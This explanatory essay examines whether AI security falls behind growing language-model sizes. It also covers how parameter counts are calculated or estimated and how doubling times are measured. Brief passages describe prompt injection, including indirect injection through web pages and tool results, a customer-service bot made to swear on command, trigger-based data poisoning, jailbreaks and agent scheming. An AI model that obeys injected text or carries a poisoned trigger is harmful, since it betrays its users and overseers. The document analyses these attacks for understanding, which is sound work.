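# Growth in the size of large language models, and whether security keeps up

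## The claim and what it takes to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts numbers called parameters inside the program to improve its predictions. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. ELMo, a well-known language model from 2018, had 94 million. In October 2021, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a model with 530 billion.

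Many people argue from such growth that security engineers cannot keep up, because model sizes double every few months and capability rises with size. Versions of this argument appear in blog posts, trade journalism and academic papers, but hardly anyone who makes it spells out every step. The omission matters because several of the steps make no difference to the conclusion.

### From a "new Moore's law" to the present version

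The 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing NLG illustrates the growth half of the claim. Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* presented it as three times the size of the largest earlier model of its type, and expected further scaling to improve performance "with seemingly no end in sight". A few days later, *Large Language Models*, a sceptical post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, put the growth of model size at tenfold a year. As a warning, it compared this growth with Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years. The post predicted diminishing returns, higher costs and new risks, and cited Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in 2018 and arose from shortcuts chip designers had added for speed. The security half of the 2021 claim was therefore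 an analogy, unsupported by measurement.

Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months (12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of 10), so "every few months" was a fair description of the trend line. The chart NVIDIA published with the announcement runs from ELMo in 2018 to Megatron-Turing in 2021, which is about 5,600 times larger. Over three to four years, that is between ninefold and eighteenfold growth a year, depending on the months one counts from.

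The last step fell short of that average, though. OpenAI's GPT-3, the previous record-holder with 175 billion parameters, came out in May 2020. Tenfold annual growth would have produced a model of about 4 trillion parameters by October 2021, rather than 530 billion. Commenters in *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noticed the shortfall, and one of them called it the biggest undershoot of the trend line so far. The model that prompted the talk of a new Moore's law was therefore some evidence, though only one data point, that growth was slowing.

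*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, gave the same tenfold rate two months earlier and compared it with hardware, which improved tenfold in four years. It concluded that training had to spread across many chips, which concerns engineering, not security.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) explicitly tie size to security in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, under the heading "The more parameters, the more vulnerabilities". They argue from two problems in training. First, the leading technique for protecting privacy adds a little random noise to every parameter at each update, so that nobody's data leaves a recognisable trace, and more parameters mean more noise. Second, defenders against planted training data mostly look for outliers and discard them. This works badly with very many parameters, because honest data scatter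 so widely that a malicious contribution no longer looks unusual.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that shares two of these authors, gives the arithmetic. Suppose a user supplies *m* examples, and each example suggests an adjustment to all *d* parameters, with an independent random error of size σ in each one. The average of the user's suggestions will typically miss the true average by σ√(*d*/*m*). If the number of parameters grows a hundredfold, honest users' averages miss by ten times as much, so a poisoner's suggestions can be ten times farther off without standing out. The paper concludes that making a model secure requires a large loss of accuracy, and that no later patch will remove the trade-off.

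This argument is serious but covers less than the heading suggests. It applies a result about estimating averages to model training, and it does not cover attacks made through the prompt. To explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine switch from the parameter count to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A developer can lengthen the context window with hardly any change in the model's size.

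Most current versions of the claim are no longer about parameters. In *AI Security Challenges We're Not Ready For* (2025), an unsourced blog post typical of the genre, Subdepthtech claims that "capabilities" are doubling every 6 to 12 months and security defenses are not. In *The LLM Arms Race*, Kim, of the Oxford Internet Institute, writes that governance is not keeping up with the speed of model releases. The figure in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* is based on measurement. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

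An older confusion is between a model's size and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the growth trend OpenAI published in 2018 was in compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) also measured compute, which they found had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so it can double while size stays the same. The claim that "AI doubles every few months" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what is doubling.

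### The vocabulary of models and attacks

Even the parameter count needs a qualification. A dense model, such as Megatron-Turing, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only some of its parts, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from early 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters in total. That was three times as many as Megatron-Turing, which Microsoft could still call the largest model of its type later that year.

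For security, the important distinction is between a model that only answers and one that acts. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An attacker might put something in or get something out through any page it reads or any tool it calls. Together, these pages and tools make up the system's attack surface.

In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, relays an account that dates the term to the summer of 2022, when he and others coined it independently. According to the same account, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers discovered that it would swear on command. Those customers typed their instructions themselves, whereas an indirect injection arrives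 in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the person using the agent may never see it.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, often only in response to a particular trigger. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, give the example of a poisoned model that returns a distorted answer whenever a prompt contains a certain politician's name. They add that poisoning does more lasting damage because it alters the model itself, while a malicious prompt normally affects one session, unless the developer later trains on that conversation.

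### Protecting the system, and protecting people from it

In this debate, "security" can mean protecting the AI system from attackers or protecting everyone else from what the system can do. Debar and colleagues, a working group on attacks against language models, used the first meaning and explicitly excluded the use of models to write malware. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, survey prompt injection, phishing by criminals and scheming by autonomous agents together. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes the overlap by saying that a model can be "the tool, target, and weapon all at once".

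A system can be easy to hijack but of little use to attackers, or the reverse. A small model with access to a company's mailbox may reveal the mailbox's contents to anyone who sends the right email, yet be useless to a professional hacker. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) might resist every injected instruction and still find software flaws for whoever holds the account. The two questions also need different evidence. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that the seven teams in a US government contest in 2025 found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. That is evidence of what AI systems can do to other software, but not of how easily somebody could hijack the AI systems themselves.

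The two meanings overlap when an attacker takes over a capable agent, because the attacker can then use its abilities. But much confusion comes from switching between them, and from a few uses that fit neither. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), for example, is about how well a model recognises anomalous input. It claims that beyond some finite size, additional parameters reduce a model's "security performance", which a reader could easily take to mean that big models are easier to break into. The proposed explanation is that a more capable model internally corrects the anomaly it was supposed to flag. If the result holds up, it bears on which model a defender should use as a detector.

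Similarly, *LLM Scalability Risk for Agentic-AI and Model Supply Chain Security* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) includes model size in a risk index. The index uses a cutoff of 20 billion parameters as a proxy for whether the model fits on the available hardware.

### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Model size grows at a steady rate.
2. Size brings capability.
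3. Capability brings wider access, and so a larger attack surface.
4. Larger models are not harder to attack.
5. Defences cost usefulness.
6. Defence improves more slowly than capability.

The claim that models have grown steadily is doubtful even for the early years, since *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) found that growth sped up markedly from 2018. The claim became harder to check when OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4. The link from size to capability rests on scaling laws, which *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes as a predictable gain in next-token accuracy when models both grow and train on more data. CSET's *Scaling AI* notes that a smaller model can beat a larger one if its developers train it for longer on more text.

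The argument for the premise about access is that agents must take in outside information to be useful. In Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue that such agents base decisions on observations they have no good way to trust. On resistance to attack, the argument requires only that size does not help, not that larger models are more vulnerable. *Scaling Trends* (2024) found that size alone does not consistently improve robustness. On the trade-offs of defence, Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* summarises Raghavan and Schneier's view as a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure.

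### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion can be true even if models do not grow steadily and size does not bring capability. Those two premises only explain where capability comes from, and the rest of the argument still works if developers get it from better data or training methods. Security can also fall behind when the model stays the same. If a firm connects one model to its mailbox in January, to a web browser in March and to its payment system in June, the attack surface grows each time without any new parameters, and security could well fail to keep up.

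The example also shows that access can widen for reasons other than capability. The firm may have added those connections because a competitor did, not because the model improved. The conclusion depends on access widening, whatever the reason.

The conclusion can hold even if the premise that larger models are no harder to attack is false, as long as attempts and access grow faster than robustness. Suppose an injection that worked one time in ten on smaller models works one time in a hundred on larger ones. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts still has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A free defence would not guarantee security either, because somebody has to invent it and install it in time. The cost of defences mainly explains why firms might leave existing protections switched off.

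The argument is much shorter for security in the second sense, protecting everyone else. It requires only that AI capabilities rise faster than the rest of the world improves its defenses. The model's own attack surface doesn't matter here, nor does the usefulness its owners lose by defending it. An entry in Schneier on Security's *Latest Essays* makes this argument, attributing the problem to the general rise in AI capabilities rather than to any particular model.

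The premise about pace is the only one that both versions need. It is nearly the conclusion itself, and the other five premises are reasons to expect it. Those reasons are not conclusive, because defenders can use capable models too. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* takes a deliberately optimistic view because AI systems are getting better at patching flaws as well as finding them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Scaling Intelligence*, from May 2026, observes that organisations built their patching routines for human speed, and leaves open whether defenders can keep pace. Miller (2026) also poses this as a question in *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways*.

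It is also the premise with the weakest measurements. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks against language models in 2023–2025 and more than 200 on defences, and concludes that new attacks appear more often than defence updates. These counts are suggestive at best, because an attack paper needs one method that works, while a defence has to hold up against methods nobody has tried yet. One would therefore expect fewer defence papers even if defenders were winning. Subdepthtech goes further and calls capability growth exponential and security growth linear, without naming a unit for either. Comparing the two requires a measure of security, such as the success rate of a fixed set of attacks or the time it takes to patch a known flaw, taken repeatedly over the same years as the capability curve.

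## Counting parameters, and estimating counts that are not disclosed

If a developer publishes a model's design, anyone can calculate its size. For most closed frontier models, developers publish neither the design nor the size, so the circulating figures are estimates. Two estimates of the same model's size can differ by a factor of six, even when they use the same method.

### Counting a dense model

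Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. The length of the list is called the model's width. Almost all the parameters are in matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the list. A matrix that turns a list of *d* numbers into another list of *d* numbers has *d*² entries.

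A standard layer has two parts. The attention part combines information from each token and the tokens before it, using four matrices of this size, or 4*d*² parameters. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, using one matrix to expand the list to four times its length and another to shrink it back. Each of these two matrices has 4*d*² parameters. A layer therefore has about 12*d*² parameters, and a model with *L* layers has about 12*Ld*².

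GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

The table that converts the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary into lists of numbers adds another 0.6 billion parameters, bringing the total to about 174.5 billion. OpenAI's published figure is 175 billion.

Doubling the number of layers doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it. The formula does not fit many newer models, which have smaller attention matrices or feed-forward parts of a different shape. For those, one has to add up the number of entries in each matrix.

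### Counting a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published enough detail about its V3 model for readers to check its parameter count by hand.

V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The first three layers are ordinary. Each of the other 58 has 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router picks eight of the 256, so each token passes through nine experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters in total. Attention uses a compressed design with 187 million parameters a layer, slightly fewer than the 4*d*² of the standard design.

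| Part of DeepSeek V3 | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Vocabulary tables, input and output | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Remainder (three ordinary layers, routers) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 671 | 36.6 |

The last row is the remainder of the 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek reports. The second column adds up to close to the reported 37 billion active parameters, which is a reasonable check on the whole calculation. The total leaves out a module that DeepSeek trained to predict one more token ahead, which can be dropped when the model is in use.

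The dense formula gives 37.6 billion parameters for V3, which is nearly the active count but only about an eighteenth of the total. The result is close to the active count because each token passes through roughly as many parameters as it would in a dense model of the same width and depth. Someone who used the formula without noticing that V3 has experts would leave out almost all of its parameters.

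### Which count answers which question

Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because any expert may process the next token and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 1.3 terabytes at two.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores fewer parameters than V3 but needs about 810 billion operations, because it is dense. Training compute scales with the active count multiplied by the number of training tokens.

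A model's total parameter count seems to be a better guide than its active count to how much factual knowledge it can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 41 mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts. Total count accounted for 67 percent of the variation in their scores, and active count for 41 percent. Part of that gap is an artefact, because most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and a correlation is always weaker over a narrow range.

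Counting all of a model's parameters can show the opposite trend from counting only those used for each token. From GPT-3 to DeepSeek V3, the total rose nearly fourfold, while the number used for each token fell by almost 80 percent.

### Estimating size from price and speed

A developer that keeps a model's size secret still has to publish a price, and any customer can measure how fast the model generates text. Price and speed both give clues about size, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory and compute with them to generate each token. On the same hardware, a bigger model is therefore slower and costs more to run.

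Erdil (2024), then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applied this reasoning to GPT-4o in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. The higher speed and lower price already suggested that GPT-4o was a much smaller model.

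To estimate GPT-4o's size, Erdil used an Epoch model of running costs, assuming NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 an hour. The model estimated the speeds and prices of serving GPT-4 and various scaled-down versions of it. In this model, GPT-4o had to be around an eighth of GPT-4's size to run comfortably above 100 tokens per second. Erdil took GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so an eighth is about 225 billion. He rounded this to 200 billion and warned that it could easily be off by a factor of 2, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion.

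The method depends on guesses about profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, ran at about 60 tokens per second and was priced at $15 per million tokens. Erdil thought that a very well optimised operator might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He reached a lower estimate for Sonnet, about 400 billion parameters, partly by assuming that Anthropic charged a large markup. If Anthropic had been selling near cost, the same price and speed would have implied a larger model.

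Speed is also a weaker guide to a model's total parameter count, because it mainly constrains the active count. Erdil estimated GPT-4o's total by treating it as a scaled-down GPT-4, which in effect assumes that both models use the same share of their parameters for each token. That share now varies widely among models whose sizes are public. In figures collected by Thompson (2026), a consultant who maintains a large table of model sizes, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses about one parameter in 6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about one in 33. A model whose speed suggests 40 billion active parameters could therefore have a total of 230 billion or 1.3 trillion.

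### Estimating size from factual recall

Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. A model cannot work out the year a small town was founded by reasoning, so if it answers correctly, it must have stored the year. Picking one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes roughly 9 bits, or four or five parameters at two bits per parameter. In principle, the number of obscure facts a model can recall therefore sets a minimum on its size.

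Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li sampled them with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. For example, Li asks for the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810) in the fifth, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh. In the third tier and above, 345 questions ask for a named computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author, so that a lucky guess at the field doesn't earn full marks.

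Li set the tiers with a ladder of six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model on the ladder answers it and the third does not.

The next step is calibration. Li ran the test on open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line,

*A* = α log₁₀ *N* + β,

where *A* is the score and *N* the number of parameters in billions. For a closed model one measures *A* and solves for *N*. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the line rested on 89 models and accounted for 91.7 percent of the variation in their scores (an R² of 0.917). According to the April table, which Thompson reproduces, GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

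Despite the high R², any flaw in the test that shifts a score by a few points greatly changes the estimated size, because the score rises with the logarithm of size. A tenfold increase in size adds only about 15 percentage points to the score, so five extra points roughly double the estimate.

### The re-analysis

Two outside readers re-ran the April code and found two such flaws. Li credits their check in a revised version of the paper.

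The first concerned the scoring. A correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score on a hard tier. The April text stated that negative tier scores stayed as they were, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which tend to make up an answer where larger ones decline. Suppose a small model gets 5 percent of a tier right and 60 percent wrong. Its score should be −0.55, but the code recorded 0. Raising the small models' scores flattens the calibration line, so each extra point a frontier model scores translates into more estimated parameters.

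The second flaw was in the questions. The re-analysis flagged 131 of the 1,400, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the hard tiers that separate frontier models. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. One question called a peak the highest mountain in Bangladesh, though later surveys had ranked it lower. The clean-up was incomplete, because the readers also found questions with no single right answer that an automatic check could not detect, such as the founding date of Oxford, which has evidence of teaching in 1096 and a royal charter from 1248.

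The two corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent interval of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They also worsened the fit to the open models (R² fell to about 0.82) and widened the interval from a factor of 3.0 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, from 41 trillion to 4.7 trillion, but the model's score was never trustworthy because its own correct answers had helped define the sixth tier of questions.

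Models of known size give some idea of whether the corrections helped. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about 1.04 trillion parameters. The April method estimated 3.1 trillion, about three times the actual count, and the corrected method estimated 680 billion, about a third too low. The estimate for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, hardly changed, going from 589 to 564 billion.

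The two readers took the size of the drop as evidence that the method cannot yet support a specific number, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as their own estimate for GPT-5.5. They still endorsed the underlying idea, and two of Li's other findings held up when they checked them: total size predicts recall better than active size does, and models of a given size have not become better at recalling rare facts since 2023.

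Li responded by removing the penalty. In the revised paper, the score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so no tier can have a negative score and it no longer matters whether the code raises negative scores to zero. Li also dropped 89 defective questions and recalibrated on 93 models. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It replaces the earlier estimate of 9.7 trillion, which still circulates.

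| Model | Li, April 2026 (trillions) | Re-analysis (trillions) | Li, revised (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.1) | 1.3 (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 (0.61–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–15.6) | 1.4 (0.25–8.0) | 1.6 (0.50–5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.4–12.0) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 (0.23–2.4) |

The revision can underestimate models that often decline to answer, because it treats a refusal as not knowing the answer and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Anthropic's recent models decline often. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and Opus 4.6 at over a trillion, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. The estimates for such models are best read as minimums. Reinstating a one-point penalty roughly doubles the estimate for Opus 4.7 and nearly halves the one for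 GPT-4.1, which almost never declines.

Li also published estimates for GPT-5.5 under twelve combinations of penalty and treatment of negative scores, ranging from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. Even under the April scoring rule, the revised data give 4.9 trillion, about half the April figure. Li puts the effect of removing the defective questions at under 5 percent, so most of that difference presumably comes from other changes, such as the choice of calibration models.

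### Why estimates beyond the largest known model are fragile

The largest open-weight model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters and the next largest has about 1 trillion, so any estimate above 1.6 trillion is an extrapolation. The smallest model in the calibration has 135 million parameters, and the slope of the line comes almost entirely from models far smaller than the ones being estimated.

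Above a trillion parameters, a small uncertainty about the slope greatly changes the estimated size. On the revised line, a model with a trillion parameters scores about 72 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6. If a tenfold increase in size still adds 15.9 points above a trillion, the extra ten and a half points imply somewhat more than 4.5 trillion parameters. If it adds only 12 points, they imply about 7.5 trillion, and if it adds 20, about 3.4 trillion. We can't determine from the open models which slope is right.

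The line may also bend, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent and frontier models already answer nearly everything in the easy tiers. Further gains have to come from the hardest questions, which also have the most defects. Li acknowledges that estimates above a trillion parameters need wider intervals than those published. The published intervals reflect how open models scatter around the line. They do not account for ways closed models may differ, such as being trained on licensed text that open developers lack.

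Li's revised estimates are consistent with one disclosure that was not used in the calibration. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters. The revised estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, with intervals of about 0.6 to 6.5 trillion. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the intervals span a factor of ten.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

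Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, avoids some of these problems by estimating only a minimum size and by testing texts that practically every developer's training data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. Each model is given a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and has to supply the next word, which larger models do better. Nikolić combined each model's results on 37 texts into one index, which he calibrated on 19 dense models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size. He therefore halves the estimate and treats the result as a lower bound. He gets a second lower bound by testing whether a model beats dense models of known size by a statistically significant margin, and reports the higher of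 the two.

For 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, none of the lower bounds exceeded the actual parameter count, but some were so low that they were nearly useless. Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro has a trillion parameters, and Nikolić obtained a minimum of 111 billion. WizardLM-2, with 176 billion parameters, was estimated at 302 billion before the halving and 151 billion after it. This contradicts his argument that a mixture-of-experts model can never look larger than its total because it uses only some of its parameters at a time. The bounds therefore hold because of the safety margin, which may not be large enough for other models.

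For closed models, Nikolić estimates minimums of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4o. The Opus 4.6 minimum is compatible with all three estimates in the table above. The GPT-4o minimum is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and with Li's revised test, in which GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent. That score corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on the calibration line, with an interval of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Three methods with different weaknesses thus place GPT-4o in the hundreds of billions, and no one outside OpenAI can probably be more precise than that.

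For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's minimum is again 111 billion parameters and Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion. The two figures are compatible, but together they do little to narrow down the model's size.

### Remarks, leaks and rumours

A chief executive's remark is better evidence than an outsider's inference, but weaker than a published configuration. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is a round number, he gave no count of active parameters, and nobody can check the total by adding up the sizes of the model's matrices. In the same remark he gave 6 trillion for Grok 5, which was a planned size because xAI had not yet released the model.

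The 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 has a weaker basis. OpenAI never published a size, and Erdil uses the number without giving a source. Thompson associates it with reporting by SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry. Repetition has made it look like a fact. On Li's revised test, GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. The leaked figure is close to the top of the interval around that estimate, so the test neither confirms nor refutes it.

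Agreement between estimators is weak evidence unless they are independent and each is sound. Thompson lists his estimate of about 5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 as a match for the 5.3 trillion in Li's April table, and he grades estimates more highly when several signals agree. Li then revised the figure to 1.6 trillion, so the two estimates no longer matched. Thompson's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which he says he published before Musk's remark, turned out to be right. But he reports receiving confidential information from several laboratories, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that success is due to his method.

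Writers also sometimes use an estimate for one model as evidence about another. Thompson cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an external check on his own figure for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil's estimate was for GPT-4o.

A figure of 10 trillion parameters circulates for both Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6. It should count as a rumour until someone traces it to a statement by the developer or to a measurement with an interval. Li's table of frontier estimates includes neither model, so the recall method provides no direct support for the figure. The figure is plausible, since it lies inside Li's interval for GPT-5.5.

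### Recording a count

A usable record of a model's size lists total and active parameter counts separately and leaves a blank where one is unknown. It also distinguishes counts the developer disclosed from those others estimated. Thompson puts his own estimates in italics and publicly available figures in upright type. An estimate also needs its method, uncertainty interval and date, because a revision can halve it within months.

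| Model | Total | Active | Status | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed | None needed |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed, and the configuration adds up | None needed |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Unknown | Executive's remark, November 2025 | None given |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | Unknown | Price and speed (Erdil, December 2024) | 100–400 billion |
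| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | Unknown | Factual recall (Li, revised 2026), extrapolated | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 433 billion | Unknown | Lower bound from famous texts (Nikolić, May 2026) | No upper limit |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Unconfirmed report | None given |
| Claude Mythos, GPT-6 | 10 trillion | Unknown | Rumour | None given |

The interval matters most for calculating growth. By Li's revised estimates, OpenAI more than doubled the size of its model, from 2.0 trillion parameters in GPT-5 to 4.7 trillion in GPT-5.5. The two intervals overlap from 1.5 to 6.3 trillion, so the data are also consistent with no growth.

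## Measuring and projecting the growth of model sizes

Calculating a doubling time from a list of model sizes and release dates is simple. Estimates differ mostly because researchers include different models and choose different start and end dates.

An analyst first chooses which models to include. These might be every model that meets some standard of importance, only the largest model at each date, or successive versions from one developer. The analyst then plots the logarithm of each model's size against its release date, so that growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. Finally, the analyst fits a line to the points, usually by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

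The slope of the line is the growth rate. If size grows by *s* powers of ten a year, it doubles every 12 × log₁₀ 2 / *s* months, or about 3.6/*s*. A slope of 0.9, which is eightfold growth a year, gives a doubling time of 4 months. With only two models, the line passes through both and the calculation shortens to

doubling time = months between releases × log 2 / log (growth factor)

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, which Erdil places two years later, had 175 billion. That is about 1,500-fold growth, or about 10.5 doublings in 24 months, one every 2.3 months.

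### The choice of window

Comparing other pairs of models gives very different results. The table below uses the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and figures from the developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for V4 Pro.

| From | To | Growth factor | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, 117 million | GPT-3, 175 billion | 1,496 | 24 | 2.3 months |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | 10.3 | 33 | 10 months |
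| GPT-1, 117 million | GPT-4, 1.8 trillion | 15,385 | 57 | 4.1 months |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion total | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion total | 2.4 | 16 | 13 months |
| DeepSeek V3, 37 billion active | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 49 billion active | 1.3 | 16 | 39 months |

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, model sizes doubled about every four months on average, but they doubled every 2.3 months in the first two years and every 10 months after that. A forecast made in 2023 from the four-month average would have greatly overestimated growth.

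The last two rows compare the same two models, but the doubling time is three times as long for active parameters as for total parameters.

### Epoch's measurement for 1952 to 2022

The best support for "every few months" is *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Epoch, July 2022). It covers 238 models (237 in the web summary). A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, set a record on a relevant benchmark, or was used in an important product such as a popular search engine. The dataset includes only the largest model from each paper. About 80 percent of the models date from after 2010.

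The table gives the web summary's central values from before and after the 2018 speed-up. The paper's own values for the first two rows are 39.1 and 4.2 months.

| Period and models | Number | Doubling time | Interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018, all | 109 | 39.7 months | 36.4 to 40.7 | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 4.0 months | 3.5 to 4.3 | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8.0 months | 7.0 to 9.8 | 0.25 |
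| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | No identifiable trend | See below | 0.00 |

The figure of 4.0 months is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. The 129 models include vision and game-playing systems, so the figure is not a growth rate for language models alone. Release date accounts for only 31 percent of the variation in log size, so models released in the same month differed widely in size. The result also depends on treating all the models as one population.

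The paper questions that last assumption because its data include many models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but hardly any in between. When the two groups are fitted separately, the smaller models double in size every 8 months and the larger ones show no growth. Much of the apparent four-month doubling therefore comes from a group of very large models that appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 came out at ten times the size of any earlier language model. The paper cautions that the split may overfit, because it divides a small sample three ways.

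For the 27 large models, the paper gives a doubling time of 209 months, while the web summary gives minus 14.2 months, which would mean that sizes halved every 14.2 months. The data behind the two figures hardly differ, but the slope is so close to zero that a small change in it can greatly change the doubling time and even reverse its sign. In such cases one should report the interval for the slope, here −0.4 to +0.2 powers of ten a year, instead of a doubling time.

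The paper tests whether the gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters could be a coincidence. It fits an exponential trend with random scatter, uses it to generate 10,000 artificial data sets with the real release dates, and measures the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models in each. It estimates the chance of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, but 1 in 50 using only language models.

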